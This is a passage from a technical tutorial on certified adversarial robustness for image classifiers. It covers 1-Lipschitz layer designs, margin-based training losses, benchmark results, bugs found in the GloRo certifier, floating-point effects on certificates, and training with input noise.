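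A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve the length of every input vector. Lai and colleagues build a square orthogonal matrix and remove the surplus rows, so the layer can shorten a vector but never lengthen it.

### Almost-orthogonal and residual layers

A layer can be 1-Lipschitz without being exactly orthogonal, and this is often easier to compute. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale each column of θ separately. Let rᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. Then the almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) uses

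W = θ · diag(1/√r₁, 1/√r₂, …),

and its spectral norm is never above 1. For θ = diag(2, 0.5), the sums are 4 and 0.25, so AOL halves the first column and doubles the second. The result is the identity matrix, whereas spectral normalisation gave diag(1, 0.25).

AOL produces an exactly orthogonal matrix W whenever the columns of θ are at right angles. Otherwise, W shrinks some directions. For example, if θ has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the singular values of W are 1 and about 0.41. Prach and Lampert found that training brings the weights close to orthogonal.

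Parseval networks kept residual layers within the limit by averaging the two branches instead of adding them. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues kept the sum, but designed the added term so that the result never stretches a distance. They introduced this convex potential layer (CPL) in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021):

f(x) = x − (2/‖θ‖²) · θ σ(θᵀx + b),

where σ is usually ReLU. The layer's table of slopes is I − (2/‖θ‖²)θSθᵀ, where the diagonal matrix S holds the slopes of σ, all between 0 and 1. The eigenvalues of θSθᵀ therefore lie between 0 and ‖θ‖², and those of the whole expression lie between −1 and 1. The expression is symmetric, so its spectral norm is at most 1.

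CPL again needs power iteration to estimate ‖θ‖. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), which Araujo, Havens and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), replaces this one number with the AOL sums:

f(x) = x − 2θ · diag(1/r₁, 1/r₂, …) · σ(θᵀx + b).

The full version also has a learned positive weight for each column. SLL's limit is exact apart from rounding because no step relies on an estimate.

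### Convolutions and the Fourier transform

These formulas apply directly to fully connected layers, but most image networks consist mainly of convolutions. As with the spectral norm penalty, constraining only the filter doesn't make the whole layer 1-Lipschitz.

A two-pixel image shows the problem. Suppose the filter has weights 0.6 and 0.8 and wraps around at the edge, so the outputs are 0.6x₀ + 0.8x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₀. The filter has length 1, but the layer multiplies the sum x₀ + x₁ by 1.4 and the difference x₀ − x₁ by −0.2, so it lengthens an image of two equal pixels by 40%.

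The sum and the difference are the two frequencies of this tiny image, and the layer acts on each separately. The discrete Fourier transform splits any image into frequencies, and a convolution acts on each separately if its filter wraps around at the edges. With suitable scaling, the transform also preserves length. A layer with 64 channels, or 64 values at each of 32 by 32 positions, has a full matrix with 65,536 rows and columns, or 4.3 billion entries. In terms of frequencies, this matrix splits into 1,024 separate 64 by 64 matrices. The convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these has a spectral norm of at most 1, and orthogonal exactly when each preserves length.

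The Cayley and BRO formulas can therefore work on one frequency at a time. Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) can do the same. This 2022 method computes θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) with ten rounds of Newton's method. Lai and colleagues found that LOT did not produce an orthogonal layer from a standard random initialisation, even with 64-bit arithmetic.

The resulting filters are as large as the image, so it is quicker to apply them in frequency space and transform back afterwards. Each layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, during both training and prediction. Wrapping also mixes the left and right edges of the image. To reduce this, Lai and colleagues surround the image with zeros and usually remove the border afterwards. Removing values cannot increase the distance between two outputs, so the guarantee still holds.

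Three other methods keep the filter small and avoid the Fourier transform. Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) assembles a k-by-k filter from 2k − 1 small orthogonal matrices. AOL computes its sums directly from the filter weights. SOC applies the same convolution repeatedly, once for each power in the exponential series, and adds up the results. It must do this for every image, even after training.

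### Activation functions

Even with orthogonal weight matrices, the activation function can still shrink the gradient. ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so it blocks the gradient there. Anil and colleagues proved that a network must be linear if its weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, its activation function acts on each value separately and never decreases, and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere.

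A ReLU network whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 therefore cannot represent even the absolute value, because |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Without the limit on the weights, two layers are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the first layer, which maps x to (x, −x), and the second, which adds two numbers, each have a spectral norm of √2. Scaling both norms down to 1 gives |x|/2.

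The MaxMin activation solves this by sorting values in pairs, so that (a, b) becomes the larger of the two followed by the smaller. It only changes their order, so it preserves length and gradient exactly. To compute |x|:

1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

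Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of exactly 1. GroupSort is the general version, which sorts groups of any size.

Anil and colleagues measured the difference on cone-shaped functions whose slope is 1 everywhere. A score of 1 is perfect. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.51, MaxMin networks 0.87 and networks that sorted each whole layer 1.00. With 512 inputs, the scores for ReLU and MaxMin fell to 0.46 and 0.72, while full sorting still reached 1.00. But full sorting is often harder to train, and MaxMin has become the usual choice.

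The same researchers also trained digit classifiers with a Lipschitz limit of 10. The steepest slopes of the ReLU network at the training images were closer to 8, while the GroupSort network came much nearer to the limit. With tight limits, up to about 10% of the ReLU neurons were active for every image, so they behaved linearly.

GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof builds new networks by taking the maximum or minimum of two existing ones, which requires stacking their weight matrices. Stacking can raise the spectral norm to as much as √2. Anil and colleagues therefore limited a different norm, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and left the spectral norm case open. In practice, they found no function that networks with limited spectral norms failed to approximate.

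ReLU can do the same in a residual network. In a CPL layer with one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the formula becomes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is −|x|. The slope is 1 where ReLU is inactive, because the input passes through unchanged, and −1 where it is active. More generally, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set. A classifier has one output per class, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent result for several outputs in the Euclidean setting. Prach and colleagues found that adding MaxMin between CPL or SLL layers still improved performance.

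### LipNeXt

Recalculating W from θ at every training step takes a lot of compute for large networks. The network in *LipNeXt* has no separate θ. Each weight matrix starts out orthogonal and stays orthogonal after every update.

An ordinary update subtracts a multiple of the gradient G, which would make the matrix W slightly non-orthogonal. LipNeXt first keeps only the part of the gradient that corresponds to a rotation,

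A = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW),

which is skew-symmetric. In its simplest form, with step size η, the update is then

W ← W · exp(−ηA).

The exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. In practice, LipNeXt uses a variant of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

SOC uses the exponential to build the whole matrix, but LipNeXt needs it only for one small step, so a few terms of the series are enough. If the size of the step, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after the squared term. This truncation stretches vectors by at most about two parts in ten million. Larger steps use one or two more terms, and steps of size 1 or more use the full exponential. Because small errors build up, the software replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

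LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. In the two-pixel example, the only filters that preserve the length of every image are (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives. Each leaves the pixels in place or swaps them, possibly with a change of sign. For larger images, the only length-preserving filters are likewise shifts, possibly with a change of sign, provided that the layer treats each channel separately, the filter wraps around at the edges and the filter is small compared with the image. LipNeXt therefore applies shifts directly. It moves a quarter of the channels by one pixel, with one sixteenth going in each of four directions, and leaves the rest in place.

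One block of the network computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix channels, and S is the shift. Because R mixes the channels first, the shift doesn't always move the same information. The learned numbers p mark each position, which helps because wrapped shifts alone give the network no information about where the edges are. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. If it takes the absolute value of half the channels instead, it can reproduce MaxMin exactly, after a suitable rotation.

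Without the shifts, each position would hardly interact with the others. Removing them reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel reduced it to 79.0%.

LipNeXt's main advantage is that it scales to larger networks, because its layers need only matrix multiplications and shifts, which run well in 16-bit arithmetic. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, a version with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for one pass through ImageNet. BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers, took 10.5 minutes with only 86 million parameters, partly because its Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

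### Attention

Many current image networks are transformers. They cut a picture into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and replace each token with a weighted average of all of them. This step, attention, computes

softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) · X W_V,

where each row of X is a token of length d and the three W matrices are learned. The input X appears twice inside the softmax, so the averaging weights depend on products of tokens.

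As a result, attention has no global Lipschitz constant. For example, if two tokens have the single values 0 and z, and all three learned matrices are set to 1, the new value of the first token is the plain average, z/2. If the first token rises slightly above 0, its products with the two tokens start to differ, and the average moves towards z. The slope of the new value with respect to the first token is (z² + 2)/4. This is 25.5 for z = 10 and about 2,500 for z = 100, and it grows without limit as z increases. Restricting the inputs to a bounded range gives a finite constant, but it can be very large.

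Brau and colleagues describe several replacements:

- Using the negative squared distance −‖xᵢW_Q − xⱼW_K‖² in place of the product makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows.
- Rescaling the attention scores during training limits their size and requires fewer changes to the network.
- LipsFormer, a 2023 design, compares tokens by the angle between them. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of a token's values and can stretch distances without limit when that spread is close to zero.

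These changes have mainly made training more stable. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For certification, a convolutional design or one like LipNeXt, which uses some transformer-era design ideas but no attention, is therefore the better choice.

### Choosing a layer

The layers differ widely in how much memory they need and when they are slow. The formulas in the table come from Prach and colleagues, except those for BRO, which come from Lai and colleagues. The last column applies them to a layer with 64 channels, 32 by 32 positions and a 3-by-3 filter, assuming three Björck–Bowie steps for BCOP and ten Newton steps for LOT. An ordinary convolution of this size has about 0.04 million weights.

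| Layer | Work at prediction time | Training memory for inputs, relative to an ordinary convolution | Numbers stored to build the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 1 convolution | 1 | 0.18 million |
| BCOP | 1 convolution | 1 | 0.15 million |
| CPL | 2 convolutions | 3 | 0.10 million |
| SLL | 2 convolutions | 3 | 0.18 million |
| SOC | about 12 convolutions | 5 | 0.04 million |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms | 2.5 | 6.3 million |
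| BRO | Fourier transforms | 2.5 | 8.4 million |
| LOT | Fourier transforms | 3 | 168 million |

The input memory grows with the batch size, but the memory for building the weights does not. For the three Fourier methods, the memory for building the weights grows with the number of positions in the image, so large images are a problem. Wide networks also need more computing time. Doubling the number of channels multiplies the time for building the weights by about eight for most methods, but only by four for SOC and CPL.

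Lai and colleagues tested the practical effect by putting different layers into the same network for CIFAR-10. BRO, SOC and SLL fitted into memory with 12 convolutional layers, but Cayley fitted with only 6 and LOT with only 2. Cayley should need slightly less memory than BRO according to the formulas, so it is worth measuring memory use before choosing a design. Despite the differences in depth, clean accuracy varied by less than two percentage points across the layers tested.

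Because these methods differ so little in accuracy, it is sensible to choose between them by speed and memory use. AOL is a good starting point for a network that must make predictions quickly, because its stored filter runs like any other convolution and its limit doesn't depend on an iterative estimate. BRO suits networks that need exactly orthogonal convolutions, if the images are small enough. SOC is a poor choice where prediction speed matters, and LOT is a poor choice where memory is limited. LipNeXt is the most promising option for a very large network, but using it means replacing the whole architecture instead of a single type of layer.

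## Training for wide margins and checking the guarantee

Once a network's Lipschitz constant is known, computing a certified radius for each prediction takes almost no extra computation. If the network has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most L and predicts the correct class with margin M, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below M/(√2·L) can change the prediction. Training has to produce wide margins for this radius to be useful, and the guarantee holds only if L is a real upper bound for the network that is running.

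### From a margin to a certified radius

The proof takes four steps. Let a be the predicted class and b any other class, and let g = f_a − f_b be the difference between their scores.

1. At the image x, g is at least M.
2. A perturbation δ changes the list of scores by d = f(x + δ) − f(x), and the length of d is at most L·‖δ‖.
3. This changes g by d_a − d_b. Since (d_a − d_b)² ≤ 2(d_a² + d_b²) ≤ 2‖d‖², g changes by at most √2·L·‖δ‖.
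4. If ‖δ‖ is below M/(√2·L), the change is smaller than M. So g stays positive and class a still beats class b, whichever class b is.

The factor √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the perturbation lowers one score and raises the other by the same amount. A 1-Lipschitz network therefore needs a margin of 0.20 to certify a radius of 36/255, 0.60 for 108/255 and 1.41 for a radius of 1.

This formula gives the radius of 0.24 for the 1-Lipschitz network in the comparison by Brau and colleagues. The ordinary network in that comparison, a ResNet-56, loses a margin of 10.2 within a distance of about 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. Even with the exact value of L, the formula could not certify a radius larger than about 0.07 for that image.

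A separate constant for each pair of classes often gives a larger radius. If the last layer is linear, g depends on that layer only through the difference between two rows of its weight matrix. The constant for g is then at most the length of that difference times the constants of the earlier layers. For a last layer with rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the difference has length 0.63, while √2 times the layer's spectral norm is 1.90, so the pairwise constant makes the certified radius three times as large.

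### Why cross-entropy leaves margins small

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the probability of the correct class and sets no target distance from the decision boundary. With two classes, its gradient with respect to the margin M has size 1/(1 + eᴹ), which is 0.5 at the boundary and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. An unconstrained network can reach a large margin by making its scores steeper, without moving the boundary.

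A fixed Lipschitz constant rules this out, but its value determines the distance from the boundary at which the gradient fades. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a range of constants and found that the predicted probabilities matched actual accuracy best at about 32. At that constant, an image with a certified radius of 36/255 has a margin of 6.4. With two classes, the network already gives the correct class a probability of 99.8%, and the gradient is 0.3% of its value at the boundary. Training therefore does little to move the image further from the boundary.

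With a constant of 1, the same radius corresponds to a margin of 0.20 and a probability of 55%, so the gradient has hardly shrunk. Training therefore keeps widening all margins, even wide ones, which lowers accuracy. Chiron and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz network was much less accurate than the one with a constant of 32.

Margins cannot all be wide. If two images of different classes lie a distance D apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D, because no point can belong to both classes. Lai and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the average margin loss. This limit rises as the Lipschitz constant falls or the training set grows. In their experiments, no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they gave more weight to a term that favours wide margins. The choice of loss therefore largely determines which images get wider margins.

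### Losses that widen the margin

The **hinge loss** sets the target explicitly:

max(0, √2·L·ε − M).

The hinge loss is zero once the network certifies an image at radius ε. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a target radius of 36/255, a margin of 0.15 gives a loss of 0.05. Every image that falls short has a gradient of the same size, whether it is nearly certified or badly misclassified. Raising ε requires a larger margin on every image and lowers clean accuracy.

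Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed a smooth version in 2018, which builds the required margin into cross-entropy. Prach and Lampert later added a temperature t. With an **offset** m, the loss is

t · cross-entropy of softmax((f(x) − m·e_y)/t),

where e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Subtracting m puts the correct class at a disadvantage during training, so it has to win by more. A typical value is √2·L·ε, the margin that the target radius requires.

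For two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin M has size 1/(1 + e^((M − m)/t)). The table shows how the settings m and t change this size in a 1-Lipschitz network.

| Setting | Margin 0 | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no offset | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Temperature 0.1, no offset | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 0.1, offset 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

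A low temperature concentrates training on images near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, which favours clean accuracy. A high temperature spreads training over all images. According to Brau and colleagues, this raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy more. An offset moves where the gradient fades, so a larger offset also widens margins at the expense of clean accuracy.

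Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing the scores by t during training is the same as training a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1/t times as large. Dividing them after training changes the probabilities but not the certified radii. The right constant is also hard to guess from a finished network. Their 1-Lipschitz network needed its scores multiplied by only 1.85 to make its probabilities realistic, whereas a factor of 32 worked best in training.

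LiST therefore adjusts the constant L during training. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature T at which the network's probabilities best fit a held-out set of images, then replaces L with L/T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and L decreases. Four different starting values of L led to the same final value. The engineer can then choose between accuracy and robustness by adjusting only the offset.

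**GloRo**, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, adds an extra class meaning "not certified". In the simplest form, its score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives its top two classes scores of 0.50 and 0.35, and ε is 36/255. The extra class then has the highest score, 0.55, so the image is not certified. If the runner-up scored 0.25, the extra class would score only 0.45, and the image would be certified. Ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, trains the network to be both correct and certifiable. Here too, a larger ε lowers clean accuracy.

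**EMMA**, a 2023 method, also adjusts the scores before applying cross-entropy, but it adapts the offsets to each image. It requires the full radius only against the closest competing class, which avoids losing accuracy to widen gaps that were already wide enough. *LipNeXt* uses EMMA, with a maximum training radius on ImageNet of 1.5 times the radius it reports.

Another approach is to subtract a multiple of the margin from the loss whenever the margin is positive. Lai and colleagues criticise this because the extra term switches on abruptly at the boundary. It gives misclassified images no additional help, and it keeps widening margins that are already large. They propose the **logit annealing loss** instead:

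−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after applying an offset and a temperature T. They use T = 0.75, an offset of 2 and β = 5. In the two-class case, the factor (1 − p)^β is about 0.65 at a margin of 0.2, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2. Images with wide margins therefore contribute very little.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the added margin term and 0.284 with logit annealing. On CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with logit annealing in a small network reduced clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%. Certified accuracy rose from 62.1% to 63.4% at 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255.

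The annealing factor may account for only part of the gain, because the new loss also has an offset and a temperature. Varying β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by less than 0.3 points, and at 108/255 the smallest β was best. Tuning the offset and temperature first therefore makes sense.

### Results without extra training data

The table gives CIFAR-10 results, taken from *LipNeXt*, for networks trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. LiResNet is a residual network trained with a penalty on its estimated Lipschitz constant, and BRONet builds on its design.

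| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL Large (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
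| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

In five years, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about 12 points and clean accuracy by about 10. Progress at larger radii is less clear. AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is 13 points lower than that of the larger LipNeXt. Judging a network by a single column can therefore be misleading, and it makes sense to start from the radius needed when choosing a network.

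The larger LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one on clean images but slightly worse at the two larger radii. *LipNeXt* attributes this kind of decline to overfitting on a small dataset. On CIFAR-100, the larger version reached 57.4% clean accuracy and 44.1% certified accuracy at 36/255, compared with 43.3% and 29.2% for Cayley Large.

ImageNet is much harder. The largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reached a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet had reached 49.3% and 37.6% without extra data. For a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt of the same size had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, while LiResNet had 18.8% and 14.2%. Training for the larger radius lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 16 points.

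Larger networks still help on ImageNet. On a subset of 400 classes, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

Attacking a certified network shows how much robustness its certificates may miss. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a medium-sized BRONet for CIFAR-10. At a radius of 36/255, the network had a certified accuracy of 69.9% and an accuracy under attack of 76.1%, so its true robust accuracy lies somewhere in that gap of about six points. At 108/255, certified accuracy was 40.4% and accuracy under attack was 62.6%. The comparison also tests the software, because one successful attack inside a certified radius proves that the certificate is false.

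### Underestimated Lipschitz constants

The proof requires L to be an upper bound, but power iteration slightly underestimates each spectral norm, and the errors multiply across layers. If the norm of each of 12 layers is underestimated by 1%, the computed radius is about 13% too large.

BRONet uses exact formulas in most layers, but training only penalises the Lipschitz constant of its first layer, an ordinary convolution. On ImageNet, several more layers are convolutions of this kind. Methods that penalise the constant usually estimate it by power iteration.

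SOC and LOT layers can also exceed their limit, because they are only approximately orthogonal. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can round a number by up to 0.4%. Brau and colleagues warn that, at such low precision, whether the constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. An engineer should therefore recompute L from the final weights, at high precision and with a method that cannot underestimate it.

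Gram iteration is such a method. It starts from the weight matrix W and repeatedly replaces the current matrix A with AᵀA, which squares every singular value. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than its spectral norm. After n steps, taking the square root of the Frobenius norm n times therefore gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of W. For W = diag(2, 0.5), whose spectral norm is 2, the bound is 2.06 before the first step, 2.002 after one and 2.000004 after two.

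### Errors in the certifier

Programming errors can also cause software to issue false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the original GloRo code.

The most striking one came from a safeguard against division by zero. During power iteration, the code added 0.000000001 to a vector's length before dividing the vector by the sum. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but with very small weights the added number can be larger than the length. The vector then shrinks at every step, and so does the estimated Lipschitz constant.

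To exploit this, the researchers trained a digit classifier on MNIST to 98.45% accuracy, with no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which left the network's real sensitivity essentially unchanged. After this change, 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified by GloRo as robust at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which GloRo had certified.

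In a separate error, the code was meant to leave only the winning class out of the comparison, but it left out every class that tied with it. If all scores were equal, no competitor remained, and GloRo certified the prediction at any radius. Such an image lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an image by gradient descent. The remaining flaw was that with extremely small weights, the computed Lipschitz constant rounded to zero, so GloRo again certified everything.

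Tobler and colleagues then wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. The replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, so its own calculations have no unnoticed rounding. The proof covers the code itself but assumes a few standard facts about matrix norms.

On an MNIST network trained with GloRo, the verified program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original code. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes, and each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to certify. For a CIFAR-10 network, computing the bounds took 19 hours. The program certified 46.12% of images at a radius of 0.141 (about 36/255), 0.30 percentage points fewer than the original.

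Verified code therefore lost very little certified accuracy on the same network. Its main restriction is that it accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of only 57.7%, and 35.95% of test images were both correct and certified. This certified accuracy is about half of what LipNeXt achieves with software that nobody has verified in this way.

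### Rounding inside the network

Even a correct certifier proves its guarantee for a network that calculates with real numbers. A deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so its scores can jump when the input changes by a tiny amount, and strictly speaking it has no Lipschitz constant.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters for the verified certifier. With its three image classifiers running in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, false certificates turned up only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, a search for pairs of ordinary 8-bit images that violated a certificate found none. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most certified images have more margin than the certificate requires.

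The result changes if an attacker supplies the weights. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to cancel the change. With exact arithmetic, the cancellation would be almost perfect. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so large rounding errors remain after the cancellation.

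The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of them at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10. These are minimum counts, because the search could have missed others.

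Murray corrected the certificate by requiring the margin to exceed the usual Lipschitz term plus a bound on the rounding error, both for the original image and for every point within the radius. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates he had found. He also adapted Gram iteration to 64-bit arithmetic while tracking its rounding errors, which cut the calculation for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to minutes. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

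The stricter test, which accounts for rounding error, reduced the share of certified images from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Comparing each 32-bit calculation with a 64-bit one gave a tighter error bound and raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the drop in certified images. The ordinary certificate is probably adequate at the usual radii for a network from a trusted source, but the check should include rounding error when the weights come from an untrusted source.

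## Adding noise during training

A simple way to make a network less sensitive is to add fresh random noise to each image every time the network trains on it. The network makes predictions without the noise, so it runs at its usual speed and always gives the same answer for the same image. Training with small amounts of noise has roughly the same effect as penalising the network's slopes, which measure how sharply its outputs change with the input. It helps a lot with grainy or heavily compressed images, but much less with deliberate attacks.

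### Noise as a penalty on slopes

Take a model that predicts wx from a single input x, and measure its error against the target y with a squared loss. Add noise ε with mean zero and variance σ² to the input. Writing E for the average over the noise,

E(w(x + ε) − y)² = (wx − y)² + 2(wx − y)·w·E(ε) + w²·E(ε²) = (wx − y)² + σ²w².

The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The result is exact for any σ. With w = 3 and σ = 0.1, the noise adds 0.09 to the average loss, whatever the input. With many inputs, the extra term is σ²‖w‖², which is ordinary weight decay.

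This penalty makes the best slope smaller. If the inputs have mean zero and standard deviation s, and the targets are exactly ax, the best slope under noise with standard deviation σ is a·s²/(s² + σ²). Noise with the same standard deviation as the inputs therefore halves the slope.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the argument to any smooth function f, provided that the noise is small. The average of (f(x + ε) − y)² is then approximately

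(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)·Δf(x),

where Δf adds up the second derivatives of f, one for each input. The last term can be negative, so it could reward the network for some kinds of curvature. But the best possible f(x) is the average target for x, and there the errors f(x) − y cancel out. To this order of approximation, only the penalty on squared slopes remains. Bishop's proof assumes a large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach that optimum. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) obtains the same penalty for a network that fits its training points, and observes that it flattens the function only near those points.

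For a general loss L, the average over small noise is approximately

L(x) + (σ²/2) · tr ∇²L(x).

Here ∇²L is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, and its trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. In *Adding noise to the input of a model*, Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) derived the higher-order terms, which matter when the noise is stronger.

With cross-entropy, the penalty depends on the network's confidence. Suppose there are two classes, the network gives the correct one a probability p, and the scores are linear around the image. The extra term is then

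(σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖∇M‖²,

where M is the margin. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the decision boundary but only about 0.007 at a margin of 5 or −5. Noise therefore does little to flatten the function around images that the network classifies confidently, whether it is right or wrong.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the general form of the penalty for noise in every layer except the last. Each noisy layer adds a penalty on the slopes from that layer to the output. The slopes of later layers appear in more of these penalties, so training smooths the layers near the output most. To check the theory, they trained small networks on images of house numbers with the explicit penalty in place of the noise. The test loss was similar to that of networks trained with noise throughout training, so at this noise level (a variance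 of 0.1) the penalty explains most of the noise's effect.

### Noise and the Lipschitz constant

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, make a stronger claim. They say that training with noise layers is equivalent to training the original network with an added penalty on its Lipschitz constant. Their argument has three steps:

1. For small noise, the average loss is the ordinary loss plus (σ²/2) times the trace of the Hessian.
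2. If the loss is convex, no direction has negative curvature. With d inputs, the trace then lies between the largest curvature and d times the largest curvature.
3. The Lipschitz constant of the loss can therefore take the place of the trace.

Step 3 is wrong because it treats curvature and slope as the same thing. The loss L(x) = 100x is convex and has a Lipschitz constant of 100, but its curvature is zero. Adding zero-mean noise to x leaves the average loss unchanged, so training with noise does not penalise the slope. Cross-entropy is also nearly linear for a badly misclassified image, where it rises almost in proportion to the negative margin.

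The claim is weak even as a statement about curvature, because the trace adds up the curvature in all directions. On CIFAR-10, a curvature of 1 in each of the 3,072 directions gives the same trace as a curvature of 3,072 in one direction and none in the others. The noise penalty is the same in both cases, although an attacker would do far better in the second.

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its input, so positive and negative curvature can cancel in the trace of the Hessian. The Hessian of x₁² − x₂² has a trace of zero everywhere, yet the function becomes steeper without limit away from the origin. The noise was also not small for pixel values between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues settled on a standard deviation of 0.2 at the input and 0.1 in later layers.

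The penalty on squared slopes remains despite these objections. For a single score, ‖∇f‖ is the slope in the steepest direction, so small noise penalises the right quantity at the training images. But like the gradient and Jacobian penalties, it does not limit how steep the network can be elsewhere, so training with noise does not by itself provide a certified radius.

### A training procedure

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, used a procedure that is easy to copy:

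1. Start from a network already trained on clean images. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.
2. In each batch, leave half of the images clean. Add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value of the other half.
3. Clip the noisy values to the range from 0 to 1, then apply the network's usual rescaling of pixel values.
4. Train with a low learning rate until the loss stops improving, then divide the rate by ten and continue. They started at 0.001 and needed 30 to 90 passes through the data.
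5. Repeat with several values of σ and compare the results.

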